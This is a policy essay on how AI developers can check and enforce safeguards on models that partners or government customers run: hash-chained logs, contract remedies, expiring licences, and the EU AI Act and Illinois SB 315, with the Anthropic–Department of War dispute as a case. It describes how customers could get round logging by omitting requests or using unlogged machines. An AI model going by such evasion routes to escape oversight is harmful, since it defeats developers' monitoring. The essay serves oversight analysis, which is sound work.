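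The chain protects records only after the customer has sent a hash that covers them. Before that, the customer could leave out a request, write a false score, or send sensitive work through a machine that keeps no log. An inspector could catch some of this by sending a few requests during a visit and checking that they appear in the log. The delay is also a drawback, because a log released after two years can show that a safeguard failed, but by then the model will probably be out of use.

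### What can a developer do after a failed check?

On a partner's cloud, the developer's remedies depend on its contract with the host. A useful contract would let the developer send probes from ordinary accounts and require the host to report changes. It would also set a deadline for repairs and let the developer suspend the model if the host misses it. Contracts between developers and large clouds are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell which of these rights developers have. If the weights are open, the developer can do little more than publish what it finds.

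The options are worse for isolated installations. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the department broke the terms. The contract language it has published ties limits on use to today's laws and policies, so a later change in policy shouldn't loosen them. It also requires testing, presumably by the department, before any use in autonomous weapons. The published clauses don't give OpenAI the right to test or audit the deployment, or to have a fault repaired by a certain date.

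Ending a contract doesn't stop a model that already runs on the customer's machines. Anthropic offered to help the Department of War move to another supplier, but it couldn't have switched Claude off. A developer could build in a licence that expires unless the developer renews it. That would give the developer leverage, but a military customer would see it as the off switch that the department feared. Such a customer may find it more acceptable if the developer responds to a failed check by withholding new versions and support while the model keeps running.

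A government can also refuse to let a supplier leave. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The department instead announced the designation, but expected Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months.

Publication also carries risks. A developer usually can't disclose faults in a classified system, and the department's memo cited Anthropic's press statements as one reason to distrust the company. The department also held it against Anthropic that someone in the company's leadership had "questioned" how a contractor was using Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. A developer without access to logs has few ways to learn about misuse other than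 asking, so a contract should state that the developer may ask.

### Which legal duties reach a model that someone else runs?

The main laws on advanced AI models place most of their testing duties on the developer. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. An incident at a host could therefore create a duty for the developer, but the host doesn't take on the provider's duties just by running the model. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a classified installation like the Department of War's even in Europe.

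The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, which requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. A developer could meet this requirement with tests on its own servers, without anyone examining the copy a partner hosts.

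Illinois SB 315 (2026) comes closer to what a developer would need. Charnock and colleagues cite section 10(a)(5), which requires large frontier developers to explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Section 10(d) requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with section 10. If a developer's framework promised regular tests of its partners' safeguards, the auditor might well ask for the results. Neither provision requires a cloud company or a government customer to give the auditor access, so the developer would still have to secure it by contract.
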